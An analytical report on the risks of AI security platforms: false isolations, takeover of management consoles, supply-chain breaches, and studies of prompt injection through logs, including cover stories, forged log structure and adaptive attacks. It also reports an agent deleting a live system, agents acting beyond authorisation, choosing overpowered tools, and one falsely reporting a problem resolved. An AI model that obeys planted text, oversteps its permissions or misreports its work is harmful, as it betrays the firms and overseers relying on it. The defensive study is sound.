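A phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network is supposed to switch to another company's, but this fallback failed for many callers. Schott found that Optus's network kept trying an emergency call for only 10 seconds, while other Australian carriers allowed between 150 and 600. Optus had reduced the setting from 600 seconds to fix an earlier problem with emergency calls on certain Google phones, and has since restored it. How much the setting contributed remains uncertain. Grahame Lynch reported in TelSoc's *News and Events* that Optus was studying how different phones behave, and that Schott thought the problem might extend to the whole industry.

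Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the procedure they were given, and that the review never explains why that procedure had seemed right. Optus's submission to a Senate inquiry partly supports this objection. According to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, the submission says three Nokia employees had reviewed an outdated document that lacked the step for moving traffic away first. If three reviewers missed the omission, telling the next engineer to be more careful is unlikely to help much. Optus said in a results announcement that its board had accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations.

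The legal consequences may be large. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, took Optus Mobile to court in July over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The total could theoretically reach about A$251 million, though courts rarely impose penalties close to the maximum.

Isolation was the cautious choice at Optus, which is the most relevant detail for a company that lets a platform isolate machines automatically. The engineers reversed it, but the failed calls could not be recovered. A platform that isolates a suspicious server has to know what depends on that server, and its records may be no better than those of the Optus engineers, whose inventory listed the firewall as low risk.

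### An agent with broad permissions

AI was involved in a service interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025, although Amazon denies that it was the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes without supervision. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. The Financial Times also described a second incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool.

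Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Its separate statement to Reuters, quoted by The Decoder, was narrower, denying only that the second incident had affected a "customer facing AWS service".

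The two accounts are closer than they sound, because in both the permissions allowed far more than the job required. Amazon accepts that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage, but the role does not explain the decision to delete a working system. That decision also took bad judgement, which Amazon's reply does not address.

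Amazon's remedy covers both problems to some extent. It now requires peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but Amazon published no figures to support the claim and has an interest in making it, because it sells the tool.

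Kiro writes and deploys software and is not a security product, but its case applies to security platforms because they hold comparable permissions and act on live systems by design. The small scale of the December incident is some reassurance about this agent in this role, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a platform that controls a whole company's accounts made a similar mistake.

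### What a 0.1% error rate means

Suppose the platform at the example firm classifies 50,000 events a day, such as logins, emails and program launches, and gets 0.1% of them wrong. That is 50 errors a day. If each error isolated a machine or disabled an account, and staff needed half an hour to investigate and undo it, the work would take 25 hours a day, or about three eight-hour shifts.

Some mistakes would matter much more than others. If 20 of the firm's 10,000 devices are servers that the business cannot run without, and errors fall evenly across all devices, the platform would wrongly isolate one of those servers about every ten days.

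A platform does not act on every judgement, so the threshold for acting matters as much as the error rate. Published measurements of automated response are scarce. Microsoft's figure of 99% or higher for attack disruption is a precision, the share of actions that targeted real attacks. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a system wrongly treats as attacks. The two measures can differ greatly because nearly all events are harmless.

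To see how much, assume that 10 of the 50,000 daily events are real attacks and that the platform catches nine of them:

| Share of harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.00018% | 0.09 | 99% |

A system that correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events would still be wrong in 85% of its alarms. To reach 99% precision under these assumptions, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 550,000, or one every 11 days. A supplier can get closer to that by setting the platform to act only on the clearest cases, but the platform will then miss more attacks or leave them to staff. A percentage alone doesn't show how often the platform will act wrongly, so a buyer should ask for the number of wrong actions per thousand devices per month and the share of attacks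 that the platform contained.

These averages also assume that errors arrive one at a time. Suppose the firm installs a new accounting program on all 10,000 devices one morning, and the platform mistakes it for malware. That single misjudgement could isolate every device before anyone has read the first alert. Two such mornings a year would produce 20,000 wrong isolations, slightly more than 50 a day would. Staff could handle 50 a day with some irritation, but each of those mornings would stop the company.

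An update to the platform's AI can cause the same kind of failure if the new version starts to treat some common activity as hostile. Staged release helps if the first group performs a wide enough range of the firm's normal work. The firm could also let the new version only advise for a week and compare its verdicts with the old version's. Neither precaution would help with the accounting program, because the platform had not changed. In that case, only a limit on how many machines the platform may isolate before a person steps in would keep most of the company running.

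## Takeover through administrators and suppliers

An attacker who takes over a firm's control plane can deliberately cause the same damage as a bad update, and can do so on every machine at once. Managed laptops and servers carry out any command that arrives with the right credentials, including commands from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account.

Antivirus software is poorly suited to stopping an attacker who controls a firm's management console, because it looks mainly for malicious files and programs that behave like malware. An order from the console to erase a laptop involves neither, since the firm installed the software that carries out the order and that software is working correctly.

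Microsoft (2026) says attackers increasingly target identities and control planes instead of individual devices, partly because misuse of ordinary administrative features leaves fewer traces. It bases this on a break-in by a group it calls Storm-2949, which used standard cloud administration features to steal data and tried to turn off antivirus protections on several virtual machines. Microsoft says its Defender product still raised several alerts that helped analysts piece the attack together, though it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

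Permissions made a large difference in that case. Two of the intruder's steps failed because the accounts involved lacked the necessary rights. Another account had owner rights over a store of passwords and keys, and the intruder took dozens of them in four minutes.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker makes surgical tools, implants and hospital beds, and has about 56,000 employees. On 11 March 2026, an attack erased laptops and phones across the company. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States, according to news reports cited that day by Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site.

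The most detailed account of the Stryker attack method comes from one unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, as relayed in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). According to the source, the attacker compromised an administrator's account and created a new Global Administrator account, which has the most powerful role in Microsoft's cloud identity system. The attacker then used the wipe command in Microsoft Intune, a service for managing a company's laptops and phones, which firms normally use when a device is lost or an employee leaves.

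The command erased nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC, which was 1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. Some of the devices apparently belonged to employees. An Irish newspaper quoted a worker as saying that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents.

A group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the attack. The group had reason to exaggerate, and Stryker's website listed employees in only 61 countries. Erasing 200,000 systems would also mean about 3.6 per employee, compared with 1.4 for the unnamed source's figure. That might be possible if the total includes servers, but no independent evidence supports it. The Record's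 *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* still repeated 200,000 as fact.

Stryker has confirmed much less about the method of the attack than about the damage. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the day of the attack, disclosed a "global disruption to the Company's Microsoft environment" but gave no number of devices. A week later, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack and urged firms to guard against "similar malicious activity that misuses legitimate endpoint management software". Stryker and Microsoft both contributed to that alert, which makes it the nearest thing to official confirmation that the attackers used Intune. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from a call with investors on 30 April, chief executive Kevin Lobo spoke of "40,000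 laptops wiped" and also mentioned people's phones.

| Detail | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Disruption to Microsoft systems, orders, manufacturing and shipping | Stryker |
| 40,000 laptops erased, along with phones | Stryker's chief executive |
| Misuse of legitimate device management software | CISA, by implication |
| Wipe command sent through Intune | Unnamed sources, to Krebs on Security and BleepingComputer |
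| Compromised administrator, new Global Administrator, nearly 80,000 devices in three hours | One unnamed source, to BleepingComputer |
| More than 200,000 systems erased | The attackers |

Lobo's figure is compatible with the unnamed source's, because the higher number could include phones and other computers.

For days Stryker said it had found no malware, but on 23 March it said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that investigators had found a malicious file the intruder used to run commands and hide activity. The file could not spread by itself. Because the intruder used this file, malware detection may have had a chance to catch the intrusion before the wipe, although it would probably not have stopped the wipe command itself. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), also dated 23 March, added that the disruption had not been limited to its Microsoft systems.

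### Three weeks without production

The attack stopped Stryker's electronic ordering, and sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Lobo said the company "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks". Stryker postponed some operations that needed patient-specific implants because it could not ship the implants in time. Its factories were fully running again in the week of 1 April.

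Stryker's first-quarter sales grew 2.6%, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. One analyst calculated that sales, excluding acquisitions and currency effects, were about $317 million below market expectations. This shortfall is a poor estimate of the permanent loss, because the attack came less than three weeks before the quarter ended and pushed many sales into later months. Stryker kept its full-year forecast.

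Lobo also said that all the company's backups had worked. Factories still stood idle for weeks, much as Delta kept cancelling flights long after its crew-tracking software was running again.

Separation between systems kept the damage from spreading further. Several of Stryker's hospital products run on Amazon's or Google's cloud, and Stryker said the attack did not affect them. One of those products was unaffected even though it used Microsoft's identity service for logins, so relying on the same supplier as the affected systems did not automatically expose a product to the attack.

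Some hospitals disconnected from Stryker anyway, as a precaution. In court papers quoted by The Record, US prosecutors said the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to rely on radio consultations and verbal descriptions. When customers can't quickly check that a supplier's service is safe, they can lose the use of it even though it still works.

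### From a management tool to a security platform

Intune is a management tool and doesn't assess whether activity is an attack. None of the published accounts suggests that an AI decision contributed to what happened at Stryker. The attack therefore provides evidence about central control but little about AI.

The point about central control applies almost entirely to an AI security platform, which also has administrators, a console and a connection to nearly every machine. At the pace reported for Stryker, an intruder in the example firm's console could send a command to all 10,000 devices in about 23 minutes. Blackpoint's agent contains a threat in under two minutes on average, but if it took the full two minutes, the command would already have gone to several hundred devices. The agent would also need authority over the intruder's new account, and the intruder might have locked it out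 first.

The damage depends on the type of command. Staff can reconnect an isolated machine or re-enable a disabled account, but an erased laptop needs a fresh installation and a backup. A platform that can only isolate machines could still stop the example firm's work for a day or more, but it would not destroy data. Many endpoint security products also let staff run commands on a machine remotely. If a firm leaves that feature on everywhere, its platform can do roughly what Intune did.

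Access to a security platform's console gives an intruder an advantage that Intune would not, because the platform is also the firm's main source of alerts. An intruder with administrator rights could exempt certain devices from automatic response or dismiss the incident that records the break-in. The example firm would then lose its defences and its evidence at the same time, while the console looked normal.

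An AI detection platform that monitors the management console from outside could reasonably flag a newly created administrator who erases thousands of devices in the middle of the night within minutes, because the behaviour is so unusual. This works only if the intruder's account cannot control the platform. At a firm that uses Microsoft products for both device management and threat detection, one Global Administrator may well control both.

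CISA's advice was mostly about the console. The agency told firms to give each administrator only the permissions needed for daily work, to use login methods that resist phishing, and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. A cap on how many devices one command can reach would also help. These measures don't depend on recognising an attack, so they can help even when the commands look legitimate.

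### Inherited trust in suppliers

A firm can protect its own administrators well and still be open to attack through a supplier. When it gives a supplier's software standing access to its systems, anyone who takes over that supplier gets that access too. The attacker may never have to pass the firm's own login checks, because the firm has already approved the connection.

The risk is greatest with managed service providers, companies that run IT for many smaller firms. A provider typically manages all its clients' machines from one remote management tool, so whoever controls the tool controls the machines. The clients may not know which tool their provider uses.

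The best-known early case was the attack on VSA, a Kaseya tool that installs programs on clients' computers. On 2 July 2021, a criminal group exploited previously unknown flaws to get past VSA's login. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, the attackers then used the product's standard functions to install ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had altered its code.

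The Record's *Kaseya* reported that the attack affected fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers but spread through them to as many as 1,500 other businesses, about 25 for each direct customer. Kaseya (2021) said it acted within an hour of the first warning. It shut down its cloud servers and told customers to turn off their own, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*. Restoration began on 11 July, so even firms that had escaped the ransomware went without the tool for nine days.

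### N-central, August 2026

Five years later, attackers used much the same route through N-central, a remote management product from N-able. A flaw let someone without credentials take full control of an N-central server and, through it, every machine the server managed.

Microsoft believes a financially motivated group linked to China, which it calls Storm-1175, probably used the flaw to spread ransomware, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*. Microsoft has not confirmed this, but the timing fits, because the ransomware first appeared on 2 August, the day the flaw became public. N-able said a "limited number" of customers were affected, and nobody has published a count of the businesses those customers serve.

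N-able detected the first attack on 31 July. Attackers got around its initial patch, so it issued an emergency fix on 2 August, found that this was not enough, and issued another on 6 August. A firm that installed every fix on the day it came out could therefore still have been vulnerable for several days, and Microsoft had previously seen the same group go from entry to full encryption in under 24 hours. The security company Huntress found that more than half of the N-central cloud servers it could reach among its partners were still unpatched after fixes became available.

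Huntress said some firms might have to turn N-central off, but warned that they would lose central visibility, patching and remote access "when they may be needed most". The example firm would face a harder choice if its platform's supplier announced such a flaw. Turning the platform off would remove all five security functions during an active attack, but leaving it on might let the attacker take over all 10,000 devices. Even basic protection that kept running without the platform would make the decision much easier.

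### ConnectWise, October 2026

Service providers use ConnectWise Cloud Backup to back up their clients' Microsoft 365 data. The application can read files, Teams data and the user directory. In mid-October 2026, an attacker obtained the application's credentials and used them to sign in to the Microsoft 365 environments of ConnectWise's users.

Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that Microsoft attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940. Just beforehand, the same group had tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, and Microsoft says the campaign was unsuccessful. The group then used ConnectWise's application to try to enter more than 2,250 tenants, each a single organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud. It used AI agents to work faster,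 but made progress only once it held credentials that its targets' systems already trusted.

The number of successful break-ins is uncertain, and Microsoft has not published a figure. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' servers in more than 1,000 tenants, and that more than 300 of the attempts appeared to succeed. Huntress cautioned that some of the tenants with apparently successful sign-ins did not have the application installed, so a successful sign-in did not always give access to anything.

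Strong login rules for employees would have done little here, because the attacker signed in as an application, which needs no person to enter a password or approve a prompt. In some tenants the attacker's agents then changed user groups, privileged roles and the credentials of other applications. Microsoft warned that such changes can keep working as a back door after a firm has dealt with the original application, in this case ConnectWise's.

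The response also left thousands of providers without a backup service and a security service just when they had to check whether someone had broken in. Jones (2026) reports in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* that ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and two connected products, SaaS Security and Cloud Management. ConnectWise said it had no evidence that the attacker had compromised backup data, and it began restoring services in phases on 21 October.

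Attackers can also steal application credentials without breaching a software supplier. In November, the security company Todyl described an intruder who had stolen application secrets, which work like passwords for programs. The intruder tried 45 applications at about 18 organisations and got into at least 33 of the applications. According to *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026), this gave the intruder access to 27 organisations, including clients of service providers. Those clients may have been exposed only because they hired the provider.

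### Counting the suppliers with access

Consolidation reduces the risk of a break-in through a supplier, but probably by less than a buyer would expect. Suppose the example firm has five security suppliers and ten others with broad standing access, such as a backup service and a remote support tool. If every supplier has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 15 is breached is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. Replacing the five security suppliers with one platform leaves 11 suppliers and lowers the chance to 20%.

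The 2% is invented, and the real chance probably varies between suppliers, because a popular supplier attracts more attacks but can also afford better defences. The firm can do more about the ten suppliers outside security. A backup service needs to read a lot of data and write it back during a recovery, but it has no obvious need to change who the administrators are. If the firm removed that kind of power from five of the ten, the chance of a breach at a supplier with broad access would fall from 20% to about 11%, without replacing any products.

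## Manipulation through the logs and alerts the platform reads

An attacker can influence an AI security platform without stealing credentials, because attackers write part of the evidence the platform reads. A web server's log typically records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. A failed login records whatever user name someone typed. A language model receives these records in the same stream of text as the supplier's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

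A firewall can block a malicious request and still copy its text into a log that an AI agent later reads. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a technique that the security start-up Tenet demonstrated in August 2026. A firewall from Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies, stopped a malicious request and logged it word for word. When someone asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the logged text. It pointed the company's web domain at the attacker's and reported the problem as resolved.

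Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, ran the attack in a lab, where it worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed permission to change domain settings, which a more cautious company would not have given it. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a setup that might be vulnerable.

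The intruder in the payroll clerk's account could try something similar. Whoever creates an inbox rule chooses its name, so the intruder could name the rule after an invented finance project that supposedly requires it. That name contains no command, and a busy analyst might believe it too.

### How one false verdict spreads

A single platform may use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents for staff and choose a response. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference by John Seymour of Salesforce, points out that agents at every one of these stages read logs that attackers largely write. Planted text could hide an attack, start a decoy investigation, prevent the agent from reaching any conclusion, or turn the agent's tools against the network.

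Suppose a planted text has a 30% chance of misleading each of three stages. If the stages judge the evidence independently, all three go wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. If the summary and the response build on the first verdict, all three go wrong in 30% of cases. The 30% is invented, but the difference between the two results comes from letting one judgement serve several functions.

Tenet's demonstration included a case of this involving Seer, an AI agent in the error-recording service Sentry. SC Media reports that Seer read a fake error report and returned the attacker's "fix" as its own finding, and that a separate coding agent then ran the attacker's program. By then, the text seemed to come from a trusted agent rather than an outsider's error report. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this spread of malicious instructions from agent to agent "cascading infection".

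Asking the model to check its own work may make its verdicts less accurate. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of agent 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day period that included an attack. One kind reviewed its verdicts with all its earlier reasoning still in context, and corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another kind first wrote itself questions to check its verdicts, and corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. When reviewing, the agents often reinterpreted the evidence they had already collected instead of looking for more.

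A design with three agents missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while the simpler agents missed at least 40.4%. One agent proposed a verdict, another challenged it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decided. But this design sent more alerts to staff, 18.4% compared with at most 14.0% for the simpler agents. However, nobody had planted misleading text in these logs. A separate reviewer that reads the same planted text could also be misled, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews.

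### Forged authority and forged structure

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text misleads a model that can only advise. They tested every combination of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks, for 48 conditions in total. The tasks were labelling a log entry as malicious or harmless, summarising it, and recommending a response. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, including 120 malicious ones that each carried planted text in a field an outsider could write to. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

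Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and commands disguised as encoded data never changed a label. Text made to look as if it came from the firm's own security staff hid 68% of the malicious entries from a classifier with no defences. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a forged verdict, corrupted 96% of undefended summaries. The corrupted summaries usually omitted or played down the attack rather than describing the entry as harmless outright, so a monitoring system that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them.

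The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% under the strongest one. This average overstates how well the defences work, because it includes two kinds of text that almost never worked and that a competent attacker would not use. The last three columns below give the success rate of whichever text worked best.

| Defence | Average of all texts | Best against labels | Best against summaries | Best against recommendations |
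|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Mark fields and remove suspicious words | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Against an attacker who picks the best text, allowing only fixed answers looks no better than removing suspicious words. For labels, fixed answers let through about twice as many attacks as marking the fields alone. The margins of error are around 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise. A fixed format limits what the model can write after reading the planted text, but it doesn't prevent the text from affecting the model's judgement.

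The exact rates are probably a poor guide to current products. Pandey and Bhujang tested one model on artificial logs, against texts that did not adapt to the model's answers. Their simulator, built from earlier research, predicted that crude commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the commands actually hid none. Results on older models can therefore overstate a weakness as easily as miss a new one.

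### When the model can run commands

If a platform only gives advice, a person has some chance to notice when it is wrong. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration of an attack on agents that both diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. The attacker starts with no inside knowledge and sends broken requests to a public website so that it logs errors containing the attacker's text. That text gives a plausible but false explanation for the errors and suggests a harmful repair, such as reverting to an old version of a program with a known weakness.

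Across 180 trials with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time. Ten standard injection texts all failed against the setup that had been easiest to attack, and in about half of those runs the agent identified the logs as malicious. The false explanation succeeded because it helped the agent finish its assigned task. Pasquini and colleagues also found that the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. These details would make the diagnosis more convincing to a person who had to approve the repair.

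Shah (2026, *LogJack*) ran a similar test in April 2026 on eight models, several of them newer. Shah put 32 attack texts and ten harmless ones into error messages, build records and other logs in Amazon's cloud. An agent could read the logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran. Each model was tested on each text five times, for 160 attack trials and 50 harmless ones per model.

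| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
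| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of the harmless logs described repairs that staff had already finished. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of these trials, with no attacker involved. Claude Opus 4.6 did so about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so its 15.6% may reflect a general tendency to act more than any effect of the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it.

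A model can recognise an attack and still act on it. Opus flagged the planted text in 80% of trials but still issued a dangerous command in some of those trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

Telling the agents to report their findings and make no changes cut the rate at which they issued the planted command to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30% of trials. Agents that follow this instruction also can't respond to threats automatically.

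Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted command in Shah's test, but SC Media names it as the model that failed nine times out of ten in Tenet's. The setups differed in several ways, but a likely reason is that Shah wrote the texts by hand in advance, while Tenet used one AI agent to attack another and used each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept. A model that passes a fixed set of tests may therefore still fail against an attacker who can test and revise the wording.

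### Cover stories against a current model

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google's Gemini 4 in November on alerts from a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its own network. Planted instructions did not cause Gemini 4 to close any attack alerts. An attacker that adapted did better by writing an innocent explanation for its activity into fields it controlled, learning whether the model had closed the alert, and trying again if it had not.

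Gemini 4 closed four of 28 attacks without any manipulation. The adaptive attacker got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, the attacker succeeded in 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a ticket number given as justification or a claim that the site's engineers had authorised an urgent repair.

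A cover story is hard to defend against because it contains no instruction, so the model can follow the rule "treat this field as data" and still be misled by the data. A good analyst would look up the ticket, and a platform can too if it has access to the firm's ticket system. For the payroll clerk, it could check whether the finance project in the rule's name exists.

Canale's attacker learned the verdict every time, an advantage that outsiders usually lack. A real intruder might infer the verdict from whether an account keeps working. A well-funded group could also buy the same platform and practise on its own copy, which is more worthwhile when thousands of firms use that platform.

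For now, ordinary mistakes may be a larger problem than manipulation. When Canale let the models judge every alert with no attacker manipulating them, 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected were left with no open alert. The same models removed about 90% of the false alarms, so a firm with an overloaded team has a reason to use them anyway.

### What defences on the input can do

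The easiest defence is to tell the model which parts of a log come from outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating fields that the cloud provider generates from those its clients supply, then shortening and clearly marking the client-supplied fields. An attacker can choose the browser name in a request but has much less control over the recorded time of arrival. Marking helped in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but 75% of summaries still went wrong when the planted text imitated the log's structure.

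Filters are meant to catch planted text before the model reads it. In Shah's test, Microsoft's detector caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google's caught none. Both detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and error codes were enough to disguise them. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, false explanations got past two detectors every time and a third detector 85% of the time. None of the three flagged a harmless entry, so keeping them should add few false alarms, but they offer little protection against this kind of attack.

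Attackers can also split a text across several log entries to get it past a filter that checks one entry at a time. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 76.4% success rate for this method. A platform that collects logs from everywhere and gives the model a long stretch of them at once reassembles the text.

A stricter option is to keep outsiders' text away from the model. Pasquini and colleagues replaced every field that an outsider could write with a placeholder, using the same placeholder each time the same text appeared. The agent could still see that one browser name appeared 500 times without reading the name. This stopped every attack they tried, and the agent solved 17 of 36 ordinary repair tasks, compared with 18 without the defence. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) also keeps untrusted text out of the model's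 main evidence and reports no successful injections in 50 attempts per configuration. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate for each configuration could still be as high as about 6%.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI security systems as well. Their defence may not transfer as easily, because it relies on outsiders' text being of little use for repairing a fault, and in security that text is often the evidence. If the example firm's platform hid the contents of inbox rules from the model, the model could not detect that the payroll clerk's new rule targets the word "invoice". A fixed rule could check the original text and pass only the result to the model, but this would preserve only that clue. The defence also fails if the firm overlooks a field that outsiders can write to.

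Combining defences works better than any single one. Karanjai and colleagues tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries and found that, without defences, an average of 83.4% of attacks succeeded. Filtering the input, hardening the instructions and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker can send thousands of requests at almost no cost. If each had an independent 8.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 58% after ten attempts (1 − 0.916¹⁰) and 93% after thirty. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that rejects a text once will tend to reject similar ones. Repeated failures may also set off other alarms.

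Because some texts will get through, the firm must also decide how much a deceived model can affect. Canale recommends that fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to staff and that the model be allowed to close only the others. In three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 attacks that the system detected reached staff whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, but it missed four of 23 in three further networks. Staff received 5.8 false alarms a day, compared with 17.8 without the model.

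In this arrangement, the adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the alert containing its cover story, but each time the attack had also raised another alert that the attacker could not write into. Seven cases are very few, but they suggest an advantage of collecting all the evidence in one place. An intruder can write a convincing browser name or rule name, but it is harder to make every other record in the company match it.

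These rules govern which alerts a model may close. A platform that can also issue commands needs limits on those commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) takes this approach.

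## Limiting what an automated agent is allowed to do

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials or deceives its language model can do only what the agent has permission to do. Restricting those permissions therefore protects a firm even when nobody can tell whether its agent is compromised, deceived or mistaken.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*). The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

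Under their principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. CISA's advice after the Stryker attack, to require a second administrator's approval before wiping devices, applies this principle.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access by default and listing what each program may do. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

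### When the program chooses its own actions

An ordinary program's job is fixed in its code. A script that disables an account after ten failed logins needs the right to disable accounts, and an administrator can read the script to check that it does nothing else. An agent built on a language model is given a goal and chooses the steps itself, so an administrator can't know in advance exactly which privileges it will need. The easy solution is to grant broad privileges, any of which the agent may then use.

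*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment let them do more than the testers had meant to authorise, so they did not have to escape from it.

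Agents also use more powerful tools than they need for routine office tasks. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three were more powerful than necessary. The weaker tools at first returned temporary errors. In more than 30% of tasks, six of the models chose a needlessly powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones.

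Errors made agents much more likely to pick a powerful tool. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, picked one immediately in only five tasks, but in 13 more after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed. This tendency is a problem in a security agent because tools are especially likely to fail during an attack.

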